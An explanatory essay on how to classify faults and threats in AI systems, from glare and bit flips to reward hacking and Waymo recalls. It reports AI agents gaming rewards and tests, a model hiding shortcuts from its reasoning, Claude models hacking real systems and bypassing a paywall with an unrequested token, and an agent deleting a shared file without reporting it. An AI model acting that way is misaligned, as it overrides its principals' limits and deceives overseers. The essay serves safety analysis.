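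People can do the same thing by accident. Suppose pickers get a bonus on days when they never make the robot stop. Some notice that it sometimes doesn't stop for people who crouch, so they start crouching near it. Others copy them, and the share of encounters with crouching people rises from 1% to 20%. If the classifier misses one crouching person in five, these misses rise from 0.2% to 4% of all encounters. None of the pickers wants anyone to get hurt, so the threat is accidental, but the company's old estimate of these misses is now too low by a factor of 20. Natural processes can adapt too. For example, when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, its past cure rate no longer predicts its future one.

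Some intentional threats hardly adapt at all. If bored teenagers throw paint at whatever robot is nearest, the company that owns the robots can count the incidents each year and forecast them about as well as it forecasts burst pipes. The choice between average-case and worst-case analysis should therefore depend more on whether the source of a threat can react to a repair than on whether anyone means harm. Intent is still a useful warning sign, because a determined attacker is the most obvious example of a source that can react.

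Intent matters more directly to what the company does outside the classifier. It can dismiss, sue or report a saboteur, and the prospect of being caught may deter others, but none of this reduces glare from the sun. The company can also publish its miss rates in glare without making glare more common, but if it published the pattern that fools its robots, anyone could print it and use it to attack them.

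The company may be able to retrain the classifier without ever knowing who chose the pattern or why. But it does need to know what else is searching for gaps in the classifier, which could include its own route software. That software loses two points for every emergency stop, so it can score higher by using aisles where the classifier fails to detect people.

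## Where is the fault when a learning agent misbehaves?

Suppose the warehouse robot can carry a crate along aisle 3, where the light is good, or along aisle 7, where glare makes the classifier output "no person" for everybody. Both trips take 40 seconds. In aisle 3 the robot usually makes one emergency stop for a picker, which carries a 2-point penalty, so its route software receives a reward of 4 points. In aisle 7 the robot never makes an emergency stop for a picker, so the software receives 6. If the company keeps training the software on real trips, the policy will shift towards aisle 7, because the reward has no term for hitting people.

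Nobody intended the agent to misbehave, so the threat is classed as accidental rather than intentional or natural. The fault is harder to identify, because the training algorithm worked correctly and the reward probably looked sensible to the engineers who wrote it.

### Three origins of accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is an early and influential account of such cases. It defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems, and sorts them by where in the process something went wrong. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

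The fault can lie in the objective. The designer specifies a goal, such as a reward, and pursuing it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so more training doesn't help. The goal may leave out things that matter. For example, a robot might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster, which Amodei and colleagues call a negative side effect. The goal may also have an easy solution that the designer overlooked, which leads to reward hacking. A robot rewarded for detecting no mess could switch off its own camera. The route software's preference for aisle 7 is similar, since the software benefits from what the classifier fails to detect.

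Accidents can also happen when the designer knows the right objective, or could learn it by asking people, but checking it often is impractical. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside mobile phones. It could ask staff whether they have lost anything, but not after every item, so it has to extrapolate from a few answers.

The last possible source of the fault is the learning process. The objective is correct, but the agent has too little data, badly chosen data or too simple a model. It may do damage while trying things out, for example by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. It may also use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

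All of these accounts trace the fault to a person. According to Amodei and colleagues, accidents happen when "we" specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other implementation errors. Even so, an analyst can't always tell which origin applies. For example, the route software has a wrong objective because its reward omits collisions. But the engineers may have known that near misses mattered and left them out because nobody could watch every trip, in which case the origin was the difficulty of checking.

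### Ten pieces of litter

A smaller example shows the difference between a bad reward and a bad algorithm. A cleaning agent works in a room with ten pieces of litter on the floor. At each step it can put one piece in its bin, empty the bin onto the floor, or wait. It earns 1 point for each piece it collects and nothing for the other actions. A practice run lasts 100 steps, and the agent's return is its total reward for the run.

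| Policy | Pieces collected | Times the bin is tipped out | Return | Litter on the floor at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then wait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tip out and recollect | 91 | 9 | 91 | 9 |

The second policy repeats a cycle of ten collections and one tip. Nine cycles take 99 steps and earn 90 points, and the agent collects one more piece on the last step. The room is still dirty at the end, but the agent has earned about nine times as much as it would have under the policy the designers intended.

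No policy can score more than 91. An agent that tips out its bin k times can collect at most 10(k + 1) pieces, and it has only 100 − k steps left in which to collect them. The first limit is at most 90 for eight tips or fewer, and the second is at most 91 for nine or more. An algorithm that finds the tipping policy has therefore solved the problem its designers set. A worse algorithm might have settled on cleaning the room once, which would have pleased the designers.

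Engineers often make an agent count later rewards for less, by multiplying the reward by a number γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. This doesn't help either. If the run never ends, the return from cleaning once is

(1 − γ¹⁰) / (1 − γ)

and the return from tipping and recollecting is that same amount divided by 1 − γ¹¹. Since 1 − γ¹¹ is less than 1, tipping earns more for every possible γ. With γ = 0.99 the two returns are about 9.6 and 91.4.

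If the designers also subtract 1 point for each piece the agent tips out, the tipping policy's return falls to 91 − 90 = 1, while cleaning once still earns 10. The same algorithm would then learn to clean the room, which is good evidence that the reward was the fault.

It isn't conclusive, though, because the designers could have kept the old reward and locked the bin. The agent could then earn at most 10 points from the litter, and it would clean the room. In the three-part definition, the event is the dirty room. Most people would call the reward the fault and the unlocked bin the vulnerability, but a mechanic who can change only the bin might reverse the labels.

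The reward is a better candidate for the fault than the unlocked bin, because an agent could still exploit the reward if the bin were locked. It could tear one piece of litter in two, or knock over a plant and collect the soil. However, the corrected reward can also be exploited. It counts anything that ends up in the bin, so an agent that has collected all the litter can raise its return from 10 to 11 by taking somebody's keys and putting them in the bin.

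### Vases and wet mops

The same exercise is possible for side effects and unsafe exploration, and the fault gets harder to locate:

| Problem | Event | Vulnerability | Fault | Grounds for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The agent leaves the room dirty | It can tip out its own bin | The reward pays for collecting litter | Locking the bin would also stop it |
| Side effect | The agent breaks a vase | Fragile things stand in its path | The reward covers only the task | Nobody can list everything the agent might break |
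| Unsafe exploration | The agent puts a wet mop into a socket | The socket has no cover | The company let the agent experiment in a real office | The agent has to try new actions in order to learn |

A small difference in reward can be enough to cause a side effect. If walking around a vase adds two seconds, and the agent loses 0.1 points per second, it gains 0.2 points by going straight through the vase. The designers can add a penalty for broken vases, but then they need one for scratched walls, one for short circuits and so on.

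Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for any change to its surroundings. The simplest version measures how far the surroundings have changed from their starting state, but the agent would then resist changes that other people make, for example by putting back a chair that somebody has moved. A better version compares the surroundings with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing. This goes wrong when doing nothing is dangerous, as when the agent is holding a heavy box. They also considered limiting the agent's influence over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory. But under that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, because the agent can either press it or not.

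If experts can't write a reward that rules out side effects, it seems unfair to call a designer's failure to write one a mistake. Amodei and colleagues noted that avoiding side effects could be each designer's responsibility, but preferred to look for a general solution because knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task. On that view, part of what is missing is a general method that no single designer could have supplied. The company still decided to run the agent in a room with vases, and an inquiry could reasonably call that a bad decision.

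An agent that explores may do harm because its learning works as intended. Suppose it takes 5,000 actions a day, chooses 1% of them at random, and 2% of those random actions are dangerous. It will do something dangerous about once a day (5,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1). Turning exploration off would prevent this, but the agent would stick to whatever worked first. The company could move the exploration into a simulation, where putting a wet mop in a socket harms nobody. But if the simulated office has no sockets, the agent will learn nothing about them, and the company will have replaced unsafe exploration with distribution shift.

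All three problems appear in complaints about current AI agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Destructive actions, the category closest to side effects, accounted for 17.2% of the reports, reward hacking for 6.0% and excessive exploration for 2.3%. Nobody has verified these reports, and the order may partly reflect what users notice, since a deleted folder is more obvious than a test that an agent passed by cheating.

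### A penalty in the wrong place

Sometimes the fault is easy to identify. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. The model could therefore reduce its penalty by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning, even if it still took them.

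*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report on a small training run that did not feed into any product. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features suggesting shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

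If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The ones the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46, roughly four times as many, while the ones it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

Google also had a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is strong evidence that the misplaced penalty caused it to stop mentioning them in the other run. Under the three-part definition, the penalty is the fault, the event is a shortcut that nobody notices, and the vulnerability is the developers' reliance on written reasoning to find shortcuts. The penalty doesn't explain why the model took shortcuts, since it was already taking them when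 the run began.

A model's reasoning can also leave out the shortcuts it takes when nobody has made a mistake in training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a reproduction of earlier experiments with open-source models. The models learned to hack their rewards across a range of settings, but this led to wider misbehaviour on only some tests. When the researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original outputs, the model hacked its reward while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty was deliberate and is common in training, so an engineer who saw the same symptom and looked for an accident like Google's might never find one.

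### Misconfigured tests and a token that nobody asked for

Several possible faults can be present at once, as a series of incidents at the AI company Anthropic shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests of hacking ability in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each model was told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

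The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to this misconfiguration. This is a natural reading because the models followed their instructions, and would have attacked only simulated machines if those instructions had been true.

Two further findings suggest that misconfiguration is an incomplete explanation. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports that, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the same model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, and affected real people and organisations. Misconfiguration could not account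 for this, because the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

The tests did ask the models to carry out attacks, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but milder cases have occurred there. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade the limits of a web-reading tool. Some of these cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considered the cases much less severe than the hacking incidents and found that they had minimal real-world impact.

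Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) gives more detail on a case in which Claude got around a fee. Anthropic staff were using Claude to collect public data for a statistics project. The state of Georgia charges for access to certain vote counts, but an old version of a state website issued access tokens to visitors. Claude requested a token without being asked to and used it to get the counts. It did not access individual voter records.

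The old website is clearly a vulnerability, but the fault could lie in at least three places. The staff could have told the model not to go around fees, the developers could have trained it to stop when it encountered one, and Anthropic could have blocked such requests in advance, as it did afterwards. Each of these would probably have prevented the event, but asking for public data was harmless, and it would be odd to call any one omission the mistake.

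Engineers may not have to locate the fault before they act. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* includes among its repairs a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That would help whether the fault was in the network settings or in the model.

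### Equal opportunities to cheat

The Anthropic incidents each happened in a different setting, so they don't show how much of the behaviour comes from the situation and how much from the model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, provides a better comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which puts 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which each agent cheats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for a third Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

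"Cheating" here is broader than strict reward hacking. Faisal describes an agent tasked with freeing up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Amodei and colleagues would probably have called that a side effect.

Every model had the same loopholes available, so the loopholes can't explain why one model cheated nearly 80 times as often as another. The difference must come from the models, which their developers trained. This suggests a human fault, since the lowest rate, 0.8%, shows that a developer can get close to zero. But nobody outside Google can say which decision, if there was a single one, separates its 8.0% model from its 62.8% one. Even at the lowest rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would have 80 cheated tasks daily.

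Unclear instructions partly explain why learning agents misbehave. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks with and without orders not to cheat. The strictest orders cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, so about a quarter of it remained. Some models cheated more under stricter orders than without them, and others switched to a different way of cheating.

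### The system as a fourth source

Some writers conclude that the system itself can be a source of threats. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed four ways an AI system might become dangerous: on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or independently. The first three correspond closely to intentional, accidental and natural sources. The fourth covers dangers that arise from the system's own development, for example when software improves itself and acquires properties that nobody gave it. He divided each of these by whether the danger arises before or after deployment, which makes eight pathways.

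Today's cases fit the fourth pathway only loosely, because developers chose the training that produced these models. One could still defend the fourth source, because the existing classification already attributes some events to a source other than the designer, even when people could have prevented them. When glare blinds the classifier, the sun is the source and the lack of training is the vulnerability, even though somebody could have trained the classifier on glare or hung blinds. Similarly, if an agent finds and uses a token that nobody mentioned, the agent's search for data could be the source and the developers' omissions the vulnerabilities.

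The fourth source would also help with forecasting, because a learning agent, like an attacker, may respond to a repair. In Google's run, a penalty that reached the model's reasoning changed what it wrote more than what it did, and in Kouremetis's tests, cheating shifted from one method to another. The company therefore needs worst-case analysis, which classifying the behaviour as "accidental" would suggest is unnecessary.

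In a group of agents, one agent's failure can become the next agent's fault, as in the dependability chain, so the nearest cause of an agent's misbehaviour can be another piece of software. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

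Those who trace an agent's conduct to a human design fault can fairly reply to this last point that people gave the agents a shared record of each other's work and could have kept cheats out of it. The same reply applies to the other cases. An engineer wrote the litter reward, somebody let the penalty affect the reasoning, and somebody connected the hacking tests to the internet. Tracing the fault to a person identifies somebody who can change something, whereas "the system did it" may end the inquiry too early. Avižienis and colleagues had a similar reason for separating incompetence from accident.

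The fourth source is also hard to delimit. The warehouse classifier also learned to depend on orange from its training photographs, without anyone telling it to, and other models learn unwanted behaviour from their data in the same way. If everything a system learns for itself counts as the system's own contribution, the fourth class will include most faults in machine learning and leave the accidental class nearly empty.

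A company could avoid this problem by naming the system as a source only when the behaviour continues after people have corrected the mistakes they can identify, or changes in response to the correction. The cheating that continued after Kouremetis's ban would qualify, but the tipping policy wouldn't, because correcting the reward ends it. The company could still record the training decisions as separate faults, so naming the system would not excuse the people who built it. Some databases of AI risks already list the system as a possible cause.

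Without a fourth class, such behaviour must be classified as intentional, accidental or natural. People usually call it accidental because they assume somebody made a mistake. But if nobody can find the mistake, the behaviour would seem to be natural under the definitions, because a natural threat starts from a process without human action. An agent that picks up a token by itself would then belong in the same class as dust and low winter sun.

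## What counts as a natural threat?

Engineers use "natural" for conditions outside the robot, such as dust and low winter sun, and for faults inside its hardware, such as a memory cell that changes its value. They also use it for drift, which is distribution shift that develops over time, even when the hardware works and the weather is fine. The company would fix each of these differently, by adding foggy photographs to the training set, replacing a chip or retraining on recent data. The three-way classification also requires a natural threat to happen without human action, and it is doubtful how many of these do.

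### One flipped bit

A computer stores each of a model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as a row of bits, each of them 0 or 1. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent E and 23 hold a fraction f. The stored number is

± (1 + f) × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷

A weight of 0.5 has f = 0 and E = 126, because 2⁻¹ = 0.5. In binary, 126 is 01111110. If the first of those digits flips to 1, E becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷. Flips elsewhere in the same weight do much less:

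| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for flipped exponent bits. If the bits are numbered from 0 at the low end, flipping bit j multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same amount if it was 1. Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it makes them enormous. A weight of 4 has a top exponent bit of 1, so the same flip would shrink it to almost zero.

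Xia and colleagues use this asymmetry to protect gradients, the numbers that determine how much each training step changes each weight. They multiply the gradients by a power of two, which turns more of the vulnerable bits into 1s. A bit flip is then more likely to erase a gradient than to inflate it, and losing one gradient does little damage.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately flipped bits while training a language model with 60 million weights. Testing one bit position at a time, they corrupted a fifth of the matrix multiplication instructions on one small part of the chip in one training step out of ten. After 1,000 steps, only flips in the exponent had made a measurable difference. Flipping some of the middle exponent bits raised the model's error, and flipping any of the three highest produced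 "not a number", the marker a computer uses for an undefined result. This was a stress test with fault rates far above real ones, so the results do not forecast what would happen in normal training.

Engineers will quickly notice an undefined result, but Xia and colleagues found faults that are harder to spot. They trained two small language models and, in 1% of steps, flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers. Faults in the queries and keys, which determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier word, barely changed the model's error at the time but left the largest change at the end of training. Faults in most other parts of the calculation caused bigger jumps that faded, so an engineer who watched only for jumps would miss the more harmful faults.

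Altenbernd and colleagues had found that faults in this part of training, where the model computes its output, rarely affected the final error. The two results may be compatible, because Altenbernd and colleagues could easily have missed small lasting changes. Error varied by about 0.006 between their fault-free runs, compared with less than 0.0005 in the other experiment.

### Defective chips in large training runs

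Silent data corruption occurs when hardware gives a wrong result without warning. Many memory systems have error-correcting codes that repair a single flipped bit in stored data, but as Altenbernd and colleagues explain, these codes don't catch errors that arise during a calculation.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) reports that a detection system in commercial use found 18 incidents in 35 million hours of GPU time, or one per 1.9 million hours (GPUs are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning). At that rate, a single GPU would go more than 200 years between incidents, but a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every eight days.

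Earlier figures are similar. Google estimated in 2023 that silent data corruption affected Gemini training every one to two weeks. Meta reported six incidents during a 54-day training run of Llama 3. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that this run used up to 16,000 GPUs. That is at most 20.7 million GPU-hours, or about one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Corruption caused only 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions. The newer rate is higher, but better detection could explain the difference.

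The textbook cause of a flipped bit is a cosmic ray, which would be a natural threat under any definition. On the ground, though, Altenbernd and colleagues describe corruption from such short-lived causes as comparatively rare. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studies models trained on machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. It attributes the corruption in large training runs mostly to hidden hardware defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough stress. The 18 incidents are consistent with this, because the detection system identified only 13 faulty GPUs. If those GPUs caused every incident, at least five incidents were repeats, and radiation is unlikely to hit the same few chips twice among thousands.

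A worn chip is a less clear case of a natural threat than a cosmic ray. Its material decays by itself, but people made the chip, chose how hot to run it and decided how often to test it. Meta (2025) tests all its machines during maintenance every 45 to 60 days. A chip that becomes faulty at a random time would wait three or four weeks for its next maintenance test on average, about half the length of the Llama 3 run. Meta acknowledges that this may be too slow for some faults, so it also runs short tests alongside ordinary work, which cover the machines in days. Relying on training results to reveal a faulty chip is risky, since *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that the model's error often looked normal while the corruption continued.

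### Fog, friction and sensor noise

Conditions around a system can make it fail even when its hardware works. The best-known test of this for image classifiers is ImageNet-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The test applies 15 kinds of simulated corruption, including fog, snow, blur and sensor noise, at five strengths each to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A classifier's score is its errors on each kind of corruption as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, a network from 2012, averaged over the 15 kinds. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

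ResNet-50, a much stronger network from 2015, scored 76.7. On clean photographs it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so it lost part of its advantage when the pictures got worse. Later models did much better, and by 2023 Meta's DINOv2, which learned from a far larger collection of images without labels, had reached 28.2. These scores aren't enough to tell how well a model will handle real fog, because ImageNet-C simulates fog by blending a random cloud pattern into an ordinary photograph, while real fog hides distant things more than near ones.

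A reinforcement learning agent also has to cope with changes in the effects of its actions. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm, then tested it on a real arm. They varied 95 physical properties of the simulation between practice runs, such as masses and friction, and added noise to the agent's observations. A policy trained without this variation failed in all 10 trials on the real arm. Policies trained with it succeeded in 89% of 28 trials when the network had a memory and 67% of 12 trials when it didn't. Memory probably helps because the agent can estimate how slippery the table is from the results of its last few pushes.

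There were few trials, and even a policy that works a quarter of the time has about a 1 in 18 chance of failing ten times in a row. But the gap between no successes and 89% is too large to be due to chance. Engineers now routinely vary their simulations in this way.

### Drift while nobody touches the robot

If x is an image and y is the correct answer, the data a classifier meets follow

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

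and either factor can drift. Suppose the classifier misses 0.1% of pickers in orange vests and 5% of those in grey coats, as in the earlier example. In a cold month, the share of grey coats rises from 2% to 30%. The average miss rate goes from about 0.2% to

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.30 × 0.05 ≈ 0.016

which is eight times as high. Only P(x) has changed, so photographs of grey coats would help.

Suppose a supplier starts wrapping its pallets in orange film. An orange shape used to be a person and is now usually a pallet, so P(y | x) has changed. The robot stops for pallets all day, and more photographs of coats would not fix this. Eventually someone gets annoyed and makes the robot less sensitive.

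In both cases people caused the drift, though nobody acted on the robot itself. Workers put on coats, and a supplier bought a different film. Drift can also happen without human action, for example when trees grow over a road sign, but a warehouse contains little that people didn't put there.

It can be hard to tell from a failure whether drift, weather or hardware caused it. In an example from the survey *Physical AI*, a robot's gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. *Physical AI* also notes that the task, the environment and the robot's body can change together, which makes it hard to identify what to adapt.

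### The fog or the decision to deploy

Suppose the company sends its robot into an outdoor yard without testing it in fog, and the robot hits somebody on a foggy morning. The fog was natural, but people decided to use the robot there without that test. A real case involving a flood shows how much it matters which of the two an investigator treats as the cause.

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Quartz (2026) attributes the flood to extreme weather in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account to the US road safety regulator, states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. So the weather hadn't stopped its sensors from detecting the water. The report describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop.

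Waymo's first fix, made the same day, was to restrict where and when its cars were deployed. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from high-speed roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. The space for the cause on the recall form is blank.

Treating the decision about where to put a system as the fault in every case would mean that no threat is ever natural, because somebody chose to put every system where it is. A flood, for example, can harm a car only if somebody sent the car there. But if the weather were always the fault, a company could ignore a forecast and then call the accident an act of nature.

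How foreseeable the condition was makes a difference to the decision. If the yard has fog on 30 mornings a year, the company can be sure that its robot will meet some, and failing to test for it is a plain mistake. If volcanic ash falls there once in 200 years, a robot with a five-year working life has a chance of about

1 − (199/200)⁵ ≈ 0.025

of meeting any, and few people would blame the company for not testing in ash. Yet fog and ash are equally natural. Only the judgement on the company has changed, which is a reason to record the source of the threat and the decision separately. The dependability scheme allows this, since it classifies each fault by itself.

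### Waymo's cars in a closed lane

Waymo's other trouble in 2026 is harder to classify. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

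According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. By the end of June, every affected car had new software meant to correct both problems.

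Even so, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. These counts can't show whether the June repair helped, because nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly. Waymo's overall safety record can't show this either. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles, but that figure is an average over all kinds of road.

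The closure itself was human-made. The road crew put out the cones deliberately, to protect people. Because people caused the closure without intending harm, the three-way classification makes it an accidental threat. This puts it in the same class as the tired employee's mislabelling of photographs, even though the crew made no mistake, as far as anyone has reported.

An investigator could avoid this by starting from Waymo's software instead of the cones. The threat would then be a flaw that developers left in, which is accidental in the ordinary sense. The regulator takes this approach in its letters on both recalls. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes the problem as software that may let a car enter a closed zone, and NHTSA (2026) describes the flood recall in nearly the same words, with standing water in place of the zone.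 But if the flood is also accidental because the software handled it badly, then so is the glare that the warehouse classifier couldn't handle, and the natural class is empty again.

In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesperson for California's regulator called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The regulator didn't need to classify the source as intentional, accidental or natural to call it a hazard, and system safety engineers use the word in the same way.

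### "Without human action" and "not anyone's aim"

People who call both fog and roadworks natural may have a different definition in mind, in which a natural threat is one where nobody aimed to do harm. (The crew did aim to close the lane, so "not anyone's aim" has to refer to the harm and not to the action.) The two readings agree about radiation and rain but disagree about much else:

| Case | "Without human action" | "Not anyone's aim" |
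|---|---|---|
| Radiation flips a bit | Natural | Natural |
| Rain floods a road | Natural | Natural |
| A factory defect corrupts a calculation | Accidental | Natural |
| A supplier changes the colour of its film | Accidental | Natural |
| A road crew closes a lane | Accidental | Natural |
| A tired employee mislabels photographs | Accidental | Natural |
| An attacker shines a laser at a sensor | Intentional | Intentional |

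The first reading misclassifies the supplier and the road crew, since neither did anything wrong. It also requires a rule about how far back to look, because most natural threats to a car in a city involve human action if traced far enough. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure in a robot's perception. Even an unlucky reflection can involve human action, such as when sunlight reflects off a shop window that somebody installed. Similarly, a road may flood because somebody let a drain block.

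The second reading avoids that search, because an investigator only has to ask whether anybody wanted the harm. But it counts the tired employee's mistake as natural, along with every other honest mistake, such as a badly written reward. This removes the accidental class and leaves the same two classes that Shirey's internet glossary used in 2000, with "accidental" renamed "natural". A company that sorted its incidents this way could put its own careless work in the same class as bad weather.

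One could narrow the second reading to events that were neither anyone's aim nor anyone's mistake. That groups the lane closure with the fog and the employee with the other mistakes, as most people would expect. However, the investigator must then decide whether somebody made a mistake before choosing a class, and people would dispute that in the flood case. Neither reading settles how to classify the learning agent that picks up an access token, since its behaviour could count as natural under both.

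Feng and colleagues don't use the word "natural" in their definition of safety, which lists random faults, adversarial attacks, environmental anomalies and model misspecification. Fog and lane closures both fit under environmental anomalies. This is convenient for an engineer working on a car's perception, since the car must stay out of a lane whether a crew has closed it or a rockslide has blocked it.

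For other repairs, it matters that people closed the lane. A crew can announce a closure in advance, unlike a rockslide, and Waymo's June changes included better ways to identify planned construction zones before a car reached them. This is a reason to keep "natural" for threats without human action, limit how far back to look for human causes, and divide the accidental class into mistakes and ordinary activity. The road crew and the supplier would go under ordinary activity, where the sensible response is to ask them what they plan to do next.

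## Can people apply the categories consistently?

Two investigators who define "natural" differently can reasonably put the same lane closure in different classes, and a regulator who added up their reports would get a meaningless total. The best evidence on how often people would disagree comes from organisations that have sorted failures or risks into similar classes.

### Microsoft's two lists

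*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written for Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, for example by poisoning its training data. It also lists six unintended failures: reward hacking, side effects, distribution shift, "natural adversarial examples", common corruptions and incomplete testing.

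Natural causes have no class of their own. Fog and image noise come under common corruptions, and a stop sign blown down by the wind comes under incomplete testing. In "natural adversarial examples", the word "natural" means only that no attacker altered the input. Neither list includes a hardware fault such as a flipped bit.

The unintended list also doesn't match its definition, which requires a "formally correct but completely unsafe" outcome. Reward hacking fits that definition, but a classifier that misreads a foggy image produces an incorrect outcome.

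Siva Kumar and colleagues tested an early version of the categories with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners, among others. Software developers and lawyers often thought of machine learning failures as ordinary software attacks, such as data theft. This could easily mislead them, because seven of the 11 intentional failures involve no unauthorised access. Microsoft then gave its machine learning engineers a threat model to use before deployment, and its security staff a standard way to rate machine learning vulnerabilities. Outside Microsoft, *new taxonomy for Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Dulaunoy, 2019) added the categories in December 2019 to the taxonomies of MISP, a platform for sharing information about attacks.

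So people found the lists useful, at least for security work. But Siva Kumar and colleagues don't report how often two people put the same failure under the same entry.

Engineers on the System Safety mailing list raised several objections. Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, pointed out that some entries are failures of a machine-learned component, while others are failures in its development that could cause the first kind. This is a serious problem for consistency. If the warehouse robot hits somebody in fog, three analysts could correctly choose different categories: "common corruption" because the classifier can't handle fog, "incomplete testing" because nobody tested it in fog, and "distribution shift" because the training photographs had no fog.

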